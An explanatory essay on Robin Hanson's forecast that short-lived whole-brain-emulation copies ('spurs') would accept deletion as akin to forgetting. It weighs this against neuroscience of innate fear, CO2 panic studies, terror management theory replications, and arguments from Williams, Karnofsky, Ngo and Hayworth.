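# Inherited fear of death and whether brain emulations could accept their own ending

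## What is a spur, and why is its ending compared to forgetting a day?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model its cells and their connections, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has done this yet. Philosophers have long discussed whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the one scanned. A much smaller literature, most of it by the economist Robin Hanson, covers how emulations would live and work.

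Because an emulation is software, its owner can copy it. Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs, to do a piece of work and then stop for good. A spur would match a human brain in every respect that matters to behaviour, so it would presumably have a human fear of death. Hanson nevertheless expects it to face deletion calmly, because it would see deletion as a kind of forgetting. Whether a mind built like ours could feel that way, and stay calm until the deletion, is a psychological question, and human evidence about fear, dying and last-minute changes of mind bears on it. Whether the spur survives in the person it came from is a separate question, relevant here only where the fear depends on the answer.

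### Copying a brain without understanding it

Building a working copy of a brain might not require knowing how it produces thought, which scientists cannot yet explain. Hanson made this point to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, using an analogy from old software. If a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer, a programmer could study what the program does and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In a brain, the cells correspond to the machine, and whatever makes someone witty or anxious corresponds to the program.

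Hanson says brain emulation needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of each type of brain cell that describes how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. He thinks none of these is good enough today, but all of them probably will be within about a century.

How much detail the scan must capture is an open question. Jim Rutt, who hosts the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, suggested to Hanson that a map of cell types and connections might be enough, but that a working model might also need the state inside each synapse (the junction between two neurons) and the gene regulation inside each neuron, which would make emulation much harder. Hanson thinks this worst case is unlikely because brains process signals, and signal-processing systems tend to keep the parts that carry the signal separate from everything else,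 as insulation separates a wire from its surroundings. Rutt replied that evolution mixes levels in ways that no decent engineer would. The difficulty of emulation matters here because a spur's fear becomes a practical concern only if someone achieves it.

A computer runs an emulation by repeatedly calculating the emulation's next mental state from its current one and input from a virtual or robotic body. To copy the emulation, someone reads out the current state as data and loads it into a second machine. At that instant the two minds are the same, including their memories of childhood and of breakfast. They become different as they see different things and as small random errors accumulate.

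Copying a brain in this way does not explain how the mind works. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, assumes that engineers will manage only a limited set of tweaks to brains they still poorly understand. Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* similarly notes that one might be able to simulate a person's brain without knowing what to change to make that person more charming. Emulations would therefore keep roughly the range of desires that people have, as Hanson told Horgan, including desires that no longer serve any purpose. The wish to avoid death is an obvious candidate. Emulation is attractive because nobody has to work out what the brain's parts do, but for the same reason, an engineer who wanted to remove this wish would find no part of the model labelled as fear.

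### The working life of a spur

*The Age of Em* assumes that emulations have become cheap and applies standard economics and social science to that world. Wages fall to near the cost of renting the hardware an emulation runs on, so any practice that saves computing time tends to spread. Spurs save a lot of it. A spur is a copy that an emulation makes at the start of the working day and that ends, or retires, by the day's close. The original emulation lives on without the spur's memories. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and many of them to last about an hour as they experience it. At a thousand times human speed, which he takes to be typical, that hour would pass in 3.6 seconds of clock time.

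Hanson estimates that spurs reduce the computing needed by a factor of two or three. This roughly fits his view that an ordinary emulation would likely work 12 hours in each subjective day, and so need two hours of computing for every hour of work. A spur that exists only during working hours needs no computing for sleep or evenings off. Short tasks save a little more. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a long essay on Hanson's book, quotes his figures that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. At those rates, a worker loses about 6% in an hour and needs six minutes to recover, while a spur that ends after the hour needs no break. However, any skill or understanding the spur gained on the job is lost when it ends.

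In one example from the review, a hospital saves the state of an emulated surgeon after a good night's sleep. It starts a copy from that state, lets the copy operate until it tires, deletes it and starts another, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep. A saved state used as the starting point for many copies of a chosen person is called a template. In another example, an emulation takes a holiday every day, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies that work for twenty-four hours and then stop. All of these workers remember a life of almost unbroken holiday, and because no spur passes its memories on, none of them remembers an ending. This affects what a spur could learn from experience about its own situation.

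### The forgotten party

"Ending" here means the permanent stopping and deletion of a spur, and the word leaves open whether this is a death. Hanson's chapter on farewells includes sections called "Ways To End" and "Defining Death", and in his own summary he writes that emulations regard a copy's ending after a short task "not as 'death,' but as a part of them they choose not ..." He applied similar reasoning to war in a passage that the newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes, writing that uploaded soldiers with a recent backup "needn't fear death" and that their commanders would lose only bodies and brains.

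The best-known support for this attitude is a comparison in Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* Suppose you go to a party after taking a drug that will erase your memory of the evening. You talk to people, enjoy yourself and perhaps have a good idea. The next morning, your memories stop just before the party. Something is gone, because the guest at the party had thoughts that nobody has now. Yet hardly anyone would say that the guest had died, or that you had risked your life by going.

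The spur case replaces the party with an hour's work and the drug with a copy. An emulation makes a spur at nine o'clock, and the spur works until ten and stops. The person who remains remembers everything up to nine but nothing of the spur's hour, just as the partygoer remembered everything up to the party. If the lost evening was not a death, it is hard to see why the lost hour should be one. The match is closest when the original pauses while the spur works. If the original carries on, two streams of experience run side by side for an hour and only one of them leaves a memory.

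The forgetting view is the claim that a spur's ending is no worse than the original forgetting some hours. This claim is about how bad the ending is, so it doesn't by itself imply that a spur will be calm. Hanson's forecast also needs the psychological claim that a spur who accepts the forgetting view will look ahead to ten o'clock the way the guest looks ahead to the morning.

The comparison also works only if the gap is short. People do not regard all forgetting as harmless. *“Better” Memories?*, a staff working paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, describes the horror that Alzheimer's disease arouses and the way one's identity is "dying" to oneself as memory goes. A spur that has worked for an hour has little that the original lacks, but after a year it may have made friends and changed its mind about important things. Forgetting the party is then a poor guide to what deleting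 the spur would destroy.

Some readers reject the comparison however long the spur runs. The newsletter Exolymph responded to the passage about soldiers by saying that going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. It added that this seemed so simple and obvious that there must be something missing. One newsletter does not show what most people think, but an emulation of its writer's brain would start out with the same conviction.

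### A conversation with one's temporary copy

Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays about what he calls digital people, tried to imagine being a temporary copy. His second sketch answers the complaint that this is a bad deal. In it, you are a digital person with a deadline at work. You contact a company that arranges temporary copies, half-listen while its staff explain the procedure, and go to bed. You wake up alone in a pleasant hotel room with a video call waiting. The caller is you, and explains with some embarrassment that you are the copy and that your job is to write the first half of a report.

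The copy objects that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The original concedes the point, consults the company's notes, and explains that the copy will work hard for a day, have dinner with favourite people at a favourite restaurant, and then go to sleep, and that life will go on tomorrow. The copy says that this still might be dying. The original replies that people might cease to exist every night when they lose consciousness, and that a new person might wake each morning with the same body, mind and memories. Tonight will be the same, the original says, except that the person who wakes will lack one day's memories. The copy has no answer, but it does not sound persuaded.

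So the original argues instead that people are counting on them both and that they signed up for this. When the copy asks what happens if it refuses, it learns that the dinner is cancelled, that it can spend the day in the hotel room, and that it will still go to sleep and end in the same way, with the deadline missed. Karnofsky supposes that some people would go ahead at this point. For those who would not, the company has a fallback. The copy can do the work and retire to a community that runs very slowly and cheaply. It can also stay at normal speed as a sort of identical twin, but then neither of them may make a temporary copy again. The sketch ends before the copy chooses.

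Karnofsky wrote the scene to make temporary copies easier to imagine. He notes that most people would go through such a conversation in their heads before agreeing, ideally with compulsory consultations. The copy in the scene never accepts that its ending is like forgetting a day. Loyalty and the discovery that refusing would gain it nothing might persuade it instead. The original admits that the reassuring phrase about waking up as the original comes from a script.

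The copy's first protest, that it had pictured itself as the permanent one, deserves more attention than its doubts about sleep. Hanson's scenario has a rule against this mistake. An emulation that orders a copy should be ready to take on any of the resulting roles, and each copy learns its role immediately afterwards. But this readiness may be hard to acquire. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, Hanson remarks that a newly made emulation would need convincing that it was the emulation, because it would remember being the human a moment earlier. A spur is in the same position with respect to its original. An original that has made five hundred spurs remembers turning out each time to be the one who would go on. The next spur shares those memories, so practice would lead it to expect, wrongly, that it would go on too.

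In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky accepts something close to the argument about sleep. He describes himself as constantly replaced by a new person who has much in common with him and whom he cares about much as he cares about friends. He says that he probably does not have the same kind of fear of death that most people have. This is a report of the belief and reduced fear occurring together, but it comes from one man who does not face deletion, and he expects many people to find his view horrifying at first.

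### Objections to the comparison

One commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the party comparison an intuition pump, a thought experiment that works by steering the reader's gut reaction, and argued that no ordinary drug could do what it requires. Alcohol stops a person from forming memories, but a drug that matched a spur would have to return the brain to exactly its earlier state. If it took effect when you were halfway through a sentence, you would finish that sentence a second time when it wore off. A name you forgot during the party would come back to you in the morning. The drug would therefore have to keep a complete copy of your earlier brain state somewhere in your head while your brain carried on as usual. The comparison was meant to explain copying through something familiar, but it depends on a drug that makes a copy.

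The best reply accepts all this but argues that the difference is one of degree. A drunken blackout erases the memory of part of an evening and is not a death, and a stronger drug would erase more. In another discussion on Overcoming Bias, a commenter argued that perfect erasure is the same as deleting someone and restarting them from a backup, which is the same as branching and quickly deleting the branch, and asked at what point it becomes killing. The commenter then allowed that the step from imperfect to perfect erasure might be that point. The reply does require anyone who sees a sharp line to justify it, but it cannot restore the comfort of the original example, which came from nights after which the drinker woke up with the same brain, hungover and perhaps vaguely uneasy about something they had said.

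Medical sedation is a closer comparison than the blackout. Doctors give midazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, before endoscopies and minor operations. At a suitable dose, patients may stay awake enough to answer questions and follow instructions, but later remember little or nothing. They agree to this beforehand, generally without thinking that anyone will die. To that extent, Hanson is right that people can know they will forget the coming hours and not dread them.

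A sedated patient's calm tells us little about how a clear-headed person would feel in the same position, because midazolam relieves anxiety, which is one reason for giving it. The patient is also drowsy, whereas a spur has to be fit for work. The drug hinders the formation of new memories but doesn't return the brain to an earlier state, and some kinds of learning can survive it. After the procedure, the patient goes home with the same brain, as they expected to. Nobody under sedation has to face the prospect that this brain will soon stop and another will carry on elsewhere. Amateur experiments are not a safe way to learn more. A commenter on the forum post *Some Experiments I’d Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* pointed out that benzodiazepine overdoses kill about 1,500 people a year, even excluding those that involve opioids.

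A commenter on Overcoming Bias questioned whether a spur would agree to end. The commenter argued that demanding mental work needs the whole person, so a spur capable of it will also be able to reflect on life and its own place in it. When its time is up, it must choose whether to continue or stop, and the commenter could not see why any emulation would choose to stop. It was also unclear who is speaking when an emulation asks itself "Do I want to remember this?", since only the original will still exist afterwards, whether or not it remembers the hour.

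One reply is that the spur shares the original's reasons. It wants the work finished and the hardware bill paid, and it knows that the original will go on pursuing everything else it cares about. Another reader in the same discussion suggested that emulations would think of an ending as stopping one branch of themselves from diverging further. Whether they chose it would depend on their resources and obligations, and a strong social taboo might develop against copies that claimed a life of their own. A few would rebel anyway, like someone in feudal Japan who refused to commit ritual suicide.

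That is a fair answer to why a spur would agree to stop. The Japanese example shows its limits, though, since a person who commits ritual suicide knows that it is death and may be very frightened. The commenter who attacked the drug had noticed the same gap. Even if selection favours emulations that make spurs, it might favour a willingness to die, as in honeybees and ants, without changing the belief that ending is dying.

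What the copy experiences during its hour also matters. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one participant observed that nobody would call the destruction of two hours of memory murder. A critic replied that this is normally true, but two hours can change a person, as a religious conversion might, and in these particular hours the copy discovers that the original intends to destroy whatever is unique to it. The copy would then instinctively see the original as an enemy. A party guest makes no such discovery about tomorrow's self. The same critic doubted that an original could ever be sure its copy did not value a separate existence. Another participant answered that the original could simply ask, which would take ten seconds, and that declining to ask would reveal a fear that the copy might say no.

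### Saying yes, complying and feeling calm

A spur that says it accepts its ending may mean it, or may have worked out, like the copy in Karnofsky's hotel room, that saying no would change nothing. Its statement is evidence about its state of mind, but weak evidence when it has no good alternative or is not yet near the end.

A spur complies if it lets its ending happen without resistance, whatever it feels. Felt acceptance means facing the ending without dread, as one faces sleep or forgetting. Either can occur without the other. A copy that finishes its half of the report and goes to bed believing that it is about to die has complied without felt acceptance. A spur with no fear might still refuse to stop because it was in the middle of an interesting problem.

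Hanson describes emulations as comfortable with making spurs, and he expects most emulations at any time to be temporary copies that will be deleted. An employer who cared only about output might be content with compliance, or do without it, since a computer can halt a program whether or not the program cooperates. If emulations complied in terror, the economy Hanson describes might still function, but the comparison with a forgotten evening would no longer describe what it was like to live in it.

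The forgetting view therefore has to be tested against felt acceptance, which raises two questions. The first is whether anything can produce felt acceptance in a mind that starts with a human fear of death. A person can be convinced that something is harmless and still fear it, so besides belief, the obvious method, we also have to consider training, the choice of whom to copy, and drugs or editing. The second is whether a spur that is calm an hour before its ending, with work to do, will still be calm a minute before it.

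## What fear of death would an emulation inherit?

People use "fear of death" for experiences that have little in common. A driver whose car skids on ice is terrified before having time to think. A healthy person lying awake in bed may be frightened by the thought of one day not existing. A parent with a bad diagnosis may be calm and still badly want another ten years to see the children grow up.

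The driver has a defensive response, an automatic bodily and mental reaction to a threat, such as freezing, flight or panic. The sleepless person has death anxiety, or distress at the thought of one's own death, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires. The parent has a considered wish to go on living. An emulation would inherit the capacity for all three, because the engineers would copy the whole brain rather than select parts of it. But each has its own triggers, so a spur's ending might set off one without the others.

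### Alarms that need no idea of death

A mouse that has never seen a hawk will freeze or run for cover when a dark disc grows larger on a screen above its cage. It doesn't have to learn this reaction. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) describes how such reactions work in rodents, the animals researchers in this field have mostly studied.

The process starts when an animal senses a threat, such as the smell of a cat. Signals travel from the nose to the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each half of the brain. From there they pass to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, which combines them with information from other senses. The hypothalamus then activates the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain, which makes the animal freeze or flee and changes its heart rate. Signals from some threats take a shorter route.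 Mice can react to a looming shadow within 250 milliseconds, so quickly that the signal may go almost straight from the eyes to the brainstem.

Predators, hostile members of the same species and pain activate separate pathways through these structures. The smell of a rival reaches different parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus from the smell of a cat, and an electric shock to the foot acts on a different part of the periaqueductal grey. People seem to have a similar arrangement. The brain-imaging study *Human threat circuits* found that threats of pain, an attacker and a predator produced distinct activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus.

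The mouse can run from the disc without knowing that hawks kill mice. In people, the same machinery can produce a feeling of dying in someone who is in no danger. Awake patients have described terror, a sense of impending death and a desire to flee when surgeons stimulated their periaqueductal grey, according to *Panic Disorder* (Del-Ben and Graeff, 2009). Such reports are rare and mostly old. In a more recent study, doctors implanted electrodes in this region to treat chronic pain, and stimulation made two patients whose electrodes lay towards the back of it feel sick, sweaty and anxious. The current presumably produced all these feelings without changing what the patients believed about whether they were about to die.

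A spur could therefore be entirely convinced of the forgetting view and still panic if something activated its midbrain. Defensive behaviour can run without any input from above the brainstem, according to the review *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, and a belief about personal identity presumably depends on the cortex, which lies above it. Whether anything would activate the spur's midbrain depends on what the midbrain responds to. A scheduled deletion doesn't involve signs of a predator, lack of oxygen or pain from the heart, to which one part of the periaqueductal grey is particularly responsive in rodents, according to *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*.

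### Panic without an amygdala

Making a fearless spur would not be as simple as targeting the amygdala, which is popularly known as the brain's fear centre because of its place in this sequence. An experiment by Justin Feinstein and colleagues at the University of Iowa shows why.

The team had worked for years with SM, a woman whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides by Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. She showed no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or haunted houses, or when someone held her up at knifepoint. The researchers asked SM and two other women with the same damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. This is a standard way to trigger brief panic in a laboratory, because a build-up of the gas is a sign of suffocation. They expected little reaction, since work on mice had shown that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide.

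All three women panicked (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats*, 2013). They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to pull off their masks. SM cried for help. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reported that all three patients said in interviews afterwards that they had been afraid of suffocating and dying.

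Although the study had only three patients, one person who panics without an amygdala is enough to establish its main point, that panic does not require one. The comparison with the healthy volunteers is less certain. Six of the 15 people in the study panicked, and if the damage made no difference, all three patients would be among those six about 4% of the time. The team suggested that a working amygdala may normally inhibit panic, which is plausible but would take more than three cases to confirm.

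The minutes before the breath matter just as much for a spur. Many of the healthy volunteers showed signs of dread as they waited, sweating as their heart rates rose, but most had little or no panic when they breathed the gas. The patients showed no fear as they waited and then panicked. A spur waiting to end resembles the healthy volunteers as they waited, except that it will never breathe the gas.

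Panic seems to depend on the body's chemistry rather than on any opinion about danger. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) had 64 healthy people inhale four gas mixtures containing 0% to 35% carbon dioxide. Distress rose with the dose, even though neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which mixture was which.

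Fear can also arise from inside the body without suffocation. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues retested two of the three patients, identical twins aged 39, this time by injecting isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both twins became anxious, and one had a full panic attack and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. Her sister felt her heart pounding and her body shaking but reported no breathlessness and did not panic.

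The study gives little support for the idea that a mind that never feels breathless cannot panic. The calmer twin felt no breathlessness and did not panic, but 11 of the 15 healthy women who received the same dose did not panic either, even though all 15 felt more breathless. There is firmer evidence that she still felt more scared when her heart pounded, despite having no amygdala and no breathlessness. Removing breathlessness from a spur's experience would therefore leave at least one bodily route to fear.

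LeDoux, a neuroscientist whom Nature asked about the first experiment, saw plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to threat responses, but "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear." That distinction matters for felt acceptance because a spur could be full of dread while sitting still with a steady pulse, or tremble for a moment without minding much.

A spur's virtual body determines whether it would ever experience the suffocation alarm. An emulated brain would include cells that respond to carbon dioxide, so its engineers would have to set the level of the gas that those cells detect. A wrong level might make the emulation feel that it was choking all day, leaving it unable to work until someone fixed the fault. At a normal level, stopping the program would not trigger the alarm, because the spur is breathing normally in the last state the computer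 calculates.

### Reminders of death

Death anxiety requires an idea of death, but not a pounding heart or a visible threat. The best-known psychological account of it is terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people want to stay alive, as other animals do, but also know that they will die. This knowledge would paralyse them with terror if they were not protected by self-esteem and by a worldview, such as a religion or a national culture, that gives life a meaning beyond survival. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their worldview more strongly.

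On this theory, the forgetting view would itself be a worldview of this kind, and a calm spur would still have the terror, but its defences would be suppressing it. As ten o'clock approached, we might expect the spur to argue for the forgetting view more and more insistently, and to become hostile to any colleague who doubted it. Before taking this prediction seriously, we need to know whether reminders of death really have such effects on people.

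The replication record is poor. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants to test whether help from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. They couldn't tell, because the effect did not appear with or without that help.

Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined the narrower claim that a reminder of death makes people follow whichever social norm they have just been thinking about. They combined 64 results and found a small to medium average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. They then corrected for journals preferring positive results and for researchers being able to try several analyses and report the best. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.15 to −0.36, where negative means the opposite effect,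 and several were too close to zero to count as effects.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), the largest recent review, is slightly more favorable to the theory. It covered at least 643 studies and applied many methods of correcting for publication bias, which often gave conflicting results. It concluded that some of the studies had detected real effects, but that most had too few participants and many individual results might be spurious. It advised researchers planning replications to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the differences between participants. A study would need roughly 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, whereas the 1989 study that first tested the theory collected data from 32.

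One part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether a reminder of death brings death to mind in the first place. About 3,400 students at 22 laboratories wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then filled in missing letters in 25 words, six of which could become words about death. COFF_ _, for example, can become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about death produced only slightly more death words, an average of 0.17 more out of a possible six.

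Half of the students read a short news article about a renovated hotel before doing the puzzle. Rife and colleagues found that, among students who had written about death, those who read the article produced about 0.2 fewer death words than those who went straight to the puzzle. Terror management theorists have often held the reverse, that people suppress thoughts of death at first and the effects appear only after a delay. The result suggests that a thought of death fades when people turn to something else, which might encourage an employer of spurs. But most of the students could expect their deaths to be decades away, while a spur that thinks of its ending may have only thirty minutes left.

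Psychologists still disagree about how much of terror management theory survives. *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, a published comment on the study by Rife and colleagues, questions whether multilab replications reveal much about the studies they repeat. In July 2025, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the social psychology of death officially dead. A week later, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Inzlicht, 2025), he introduced a reply from his friend Steven Heine, whom he had accused of motivated reasoning.

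Most of this dispute concerns what people do after a reminder of death, such as criticising foreigners or praising their own country. For spurs, the more basic question is whether the thought of death makes people anxious. Researchers long assumed that it does. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory*, a review of the experiments that eventually tested this, reports that heightened awareness of death did raise anxiety and lower well-being, at least in some people. These results deserve some caution because the field has a record of small samples. But the failed replications don't show that people are indifferent to death, since a student's reaction to writing a paragraph about dying is weak evidence of how someone would react if they expected to stop existing within the hour.

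### Did evolution give us a fear of death itself?

Evolutionary psychologists have criticised terror management theory for starting from a general drive to survive. Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, points out that natural selection favours survival only insofar as it leads to offspring. A peacock's tail attracts predators, but it has spread because it also attracts mates. Men take risks that can win them status and partners, and they die on average about seven years earlier than women. Selection of this kind gives no reason to expect staying alive to be any animal's master motive.

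In Buss's account, selection produced particular fears that match the dangers our ancestors faced. People readily become afraid of snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers. They also worry about exclusion from their group, which could once have left them without protection or the chance to find a mate. Each of these fears prompts a useful action, such as stepping back from a cliff, but no action can prevent eventual death. Buss asks why knowing they will die should make people anxious, when it might as easily have led them to plan their lives carefully or to have as much sex as possible.

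He adds that if anxiety about death did interfere with daily life, selection could have found a simpler remedy than self-esteem, religion and the other mechanisms the theory requires. Navarrete and Fessler (2005), in *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges*, also reject existential fear as the explanation for the experimental results. They argue that people rally to their group in response to many kinds of threat because allies are useful against most of them. Supporters of terror management theory replied, in *On the compatibility of terror management theory*, that this alternative linked a wide range of threats to an even wider range of behaviour without specifying the coalitions involved. They also cited more than 300 supporting studies, though the replications have since made that number less impressive.

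Buss's argument makes it doubtful that selection built a special fear of not existing, but it doesn't show that people lack one. Humans can imagine the distant future and dread losing what they value, and a creature with both abilities may come to dread its own death even though neither evolved for that purpose. Similarly, humans weren't selected for reading, yet most adults can't look at a word in their own language without reading it. Emulation would preserve a learned fear of death as faithfully as an evolved fear of snakes, because the scan records the adult brain, including whatever the person learned as a child from a grandparent's funeral.

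The origin of the fear still matters because it affects what might trigger it. When people try to imagine being dead, many picture something they could experience, such as lying in the dark, alone and unable to breathe. Darkness, isolation and suffocation are old dangers that each trigger their own fear. If death anxiety comes mostly from these images, a spur that understood that its ending would involve none of these things might have little left to fear. But some people say they dread the absence itself. Hearing that the ending won't be dark wouldn't comfort them, because they never thought it would feel like anything.

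Natural selection also could not have favoured people who were calm about being a spur or people who resisted it, because none of our ancestors had a copy that would carry on in their place. An emulation facing deletion would have to rely on reactions that developed for other situations.

### Unfinished business

A person with no phobias and no dread of nothingness might still have good reasons to want to live. The philosopher Bernard Williams analysed these reasons in his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Many of our desires depend on the assumption that we will be alive. I want dinner tomorrow because I expect to be alive and hungry, but if I died tonight, missing dinner would be no loss. Such desires give us no reason to stay alive. Williams called desires that do not depend on this assumption categorical desires. A woman who wants to finish her novel or bring up her son has a reason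 to avoid death, because death would stop her.

The essay takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has used an elixir to live for 342 years. She has run out of categorical desires, everything bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought she was right to stop, but that death is normally an evil for people who still have such desires.

A new spur has all the categorical desires of its original, but the original can still pursue them after the spur ends. If the woman's spur stops at ten o'clock, her original will still write the novel, and her son will still have a mother who remembers his whole childhood. Unlike a dying parent who hopes that relatives will look after the children, the spur can leave its projects to someone with the same plans and the same ability to carry them out. If the spur's considered wish to live consisted entirely of such projects,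 it would have almost no reason to mind ending.

Two kinds of desire are harder to hand over to the original. The first kind arises during the spur's hour. The spur may have thought of a better ending for the novel or made a friend at work, and the original won't know. The spur could leave a note about the ending, but a note would be a poor substitute for the friendship. The second kind is a desire to take part in something oneself. A father may want his daughter to have a happy wedding and also want to be there. If the original goes in the spur's place, the daughter has her father at the wedding, but the spur gets what it wanted only if it counts the original as itself. Buss begins his article with a Woody Allen joke on the same theme, that he would rather achieve immortality by not dying than through his work.

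In *My attitude towards death*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on his own experience to make a related distinction between fearing death and loving life. His fear was strongest in primary school and had little to do with missing anything in particular. It was so unpleasant that he learned to suppress it. As he grew older, he found arguments about the good things a longer life would bring more appealing. But many of his motives concern only the near future, and he finds it hard to imagine what career success would mean over thousands of years. He concludes that most of his motivation to avoid death in the long term still comes from the fear, although he seldom feels it.

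Ngo's account is one man's introspection, and he suspects that most people fear death less than he did. But it points to a weakness in the best argument for a spur to face its ending calmly, which is that its projects are safe with the original. That argument could reassure a spur that minded its ending only because of its projects. Ngo's childhood fear was not about projects, and someone with that fear could accept that the original will miss nothing and still be just as afraid.

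Ngo has also tried to reduce his fear of death by talking to it. He expected the frightened part of him to resist, because it wanted to make sure that he stayed ambitious and kept trying to avoid death. He thinks his excitement about the future has helped to quieten the fear by giving that part some assurance that he would do so anyway. A spur is not going to avoid its ending, so it could promise its fear only that the original would keep trying to live.

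Ngo finds it very compelling that there is no fact about which of two identical duplicates is really him. He suggests people think otherwise because duplication never happened while our minds were evolving, and he can imagine that, in a world full of copies, evolution would replace the idea of one's own survival with the survival of a copy. Yet he would strongly prefer a method of uploading that left his original brain intact to one that destroyed it, because something about the continuity of experience still puzzles him. His caution is reasonable for an irreversible choice, but it also means an emulation of him would start out with both a good argument for the forgetting view and an unresolved doubt about it.

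### Five minutes to ten

At five minutes to ten, the nine-o'clock spur from the earlier example has finished its report and is sitting in a virtual office that looks like the original's. It is in no pain, it is breathing normally, and nobody is threatening it. The room looks the same as it did at nine, except for the clock.

The spur's innate alarms have nothing to respond to. They developed in conditions of pain, breathlessness or visible danger, and most human deaths involve some of these. The spur will get no signal from its body, even at ten o'clock, because the shutdown takes place between one mental state and the next. Silva and colleagues explain that animals learn to fear a neutral place or sound after experiencing something bad along with it. The spur can't have learned to fear the office this way, because no spur remembers an ending.

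Anticipation can still trigger the alarm. The healthy volunteers in Iowa were safe and breathing ordinary air, but many of them began to sweat as they waited for the gas. The spur also knows what is coming. If it thinks of ten o'clock as its death, its heart may start to pound, and the experiment with the twins suggests that a pounding heart can produce anxiety by itself. The spur might then take its anxiety as evidence that something terrible was about to happen.

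A few spurs might panic without thinking about their ending. People with panic disorder have sudden attacks that peak within ten minutes and often include a fear of dying. Del-Ben and Graeff note that carbon dioxide or an infusion of sodium lactate brings on an attack in about 60% to 80% of these patients, compared with at most 20% of healthy people. An emulation of someone with this disorder could have an attack at five to ten, as at any other time of day. For most people, though, a quiet room and a healthy virtual body would probably remove the usual causes of panic, leaving the thought of the ending as the main possible trigger.

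The considered wish to live would mostly be satisfied, since the original is about to go home and continue with the novel and the child. The emulation might still regret that nobody will remember an idea or a conversation. After one hour of routine work, this regret could be no worse than that of losing a page of notes.

Death anxiety is the part that the room does least to remove. A thought is enough to trigger it, and the spur has five minutes to think after finishing the report. Even a spur that was 90% confident in the forgetting view would see a one-in-ten chance of death at ten o'clock, and few people would be relaxed about a medical procedure with those odds.

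## Can belief and training make an ending feel like forgetting?

In a quiet office, nothing is more likely to frighten a spur than the thought of its ending, so the obvious remedy is to change how it thinks about that ending. An employer would prefer a good argument to altering the spur's brain, because arguments cost nothing to copy and nobody has to deceive a spur that finds one convincing.

### Overruling an instinct

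The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argues in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that people recoil from the end of one body because of an instinct that no longer makes sense once copies exist. Evolution gave us a strong drive to preserve ourselves because, throughout our history, each person had only one body, and protecting it protected their genes. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser retold Hayworth's bluntest example on the blog 13.7 Cosmos & Culture (2015). Suppose an identical copy of you exists with all your memories, and someone points a gun at your head. Most people would push the gun away or hide, but Hayworth asks whether they should, given that the copy will live.

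Hayworth's answer depends on what makes someone the person they are. He separates what a person is experiencing at one moment from the memories, skills and habits built up over a lifetime. The momentary experience is small and not very personal. Two people standing in the same corner of a room see almost the same thing, and when Ken is happy, his experience is more like John's happiness than his own sadness. Ken's memories, skills and habits make him unique. We overlook this because we can recall any memory so quickly that they all seem present at once. Similarly, our whole field of vision seems sharp, although the eye sees fine detail only in a patch about twice the width of a thumbnail at arm's length.

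A spur that accepted this would have little to fear. If it identified with its store of memories, the original would still have nearly all of them. If it identified with the bare experience of the moment, it would share that with everyone, which Hayworth thinks makes personal death meaningless.

However, his own thought experiment suggests that accepting the argument would not be enough. A researcher pokes John in the arm with a pin and says that another poke will follow in ten minutes. John is anxious because he expects it to hurt. The researcher then offers to put him through a perfect copying machine and poke only one of the two resulting Johns. John, who helped build the machine, says it makes no difference which one. After the copying, the researcher tells John A that he will be poked. John A recoils, and John B is visibly relieved, though he offers to take John A's place.

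Hayworth concludes that people are illogical about the self. In his thought experiment, John understands the machine and gives the approved answer in advance, but he is still afraid as soon as he learns which copy he is. Nobody has run the experiment, but if Hayworth is right about how John would react, a spur may react the same way, because it also learns its role only after the copying.

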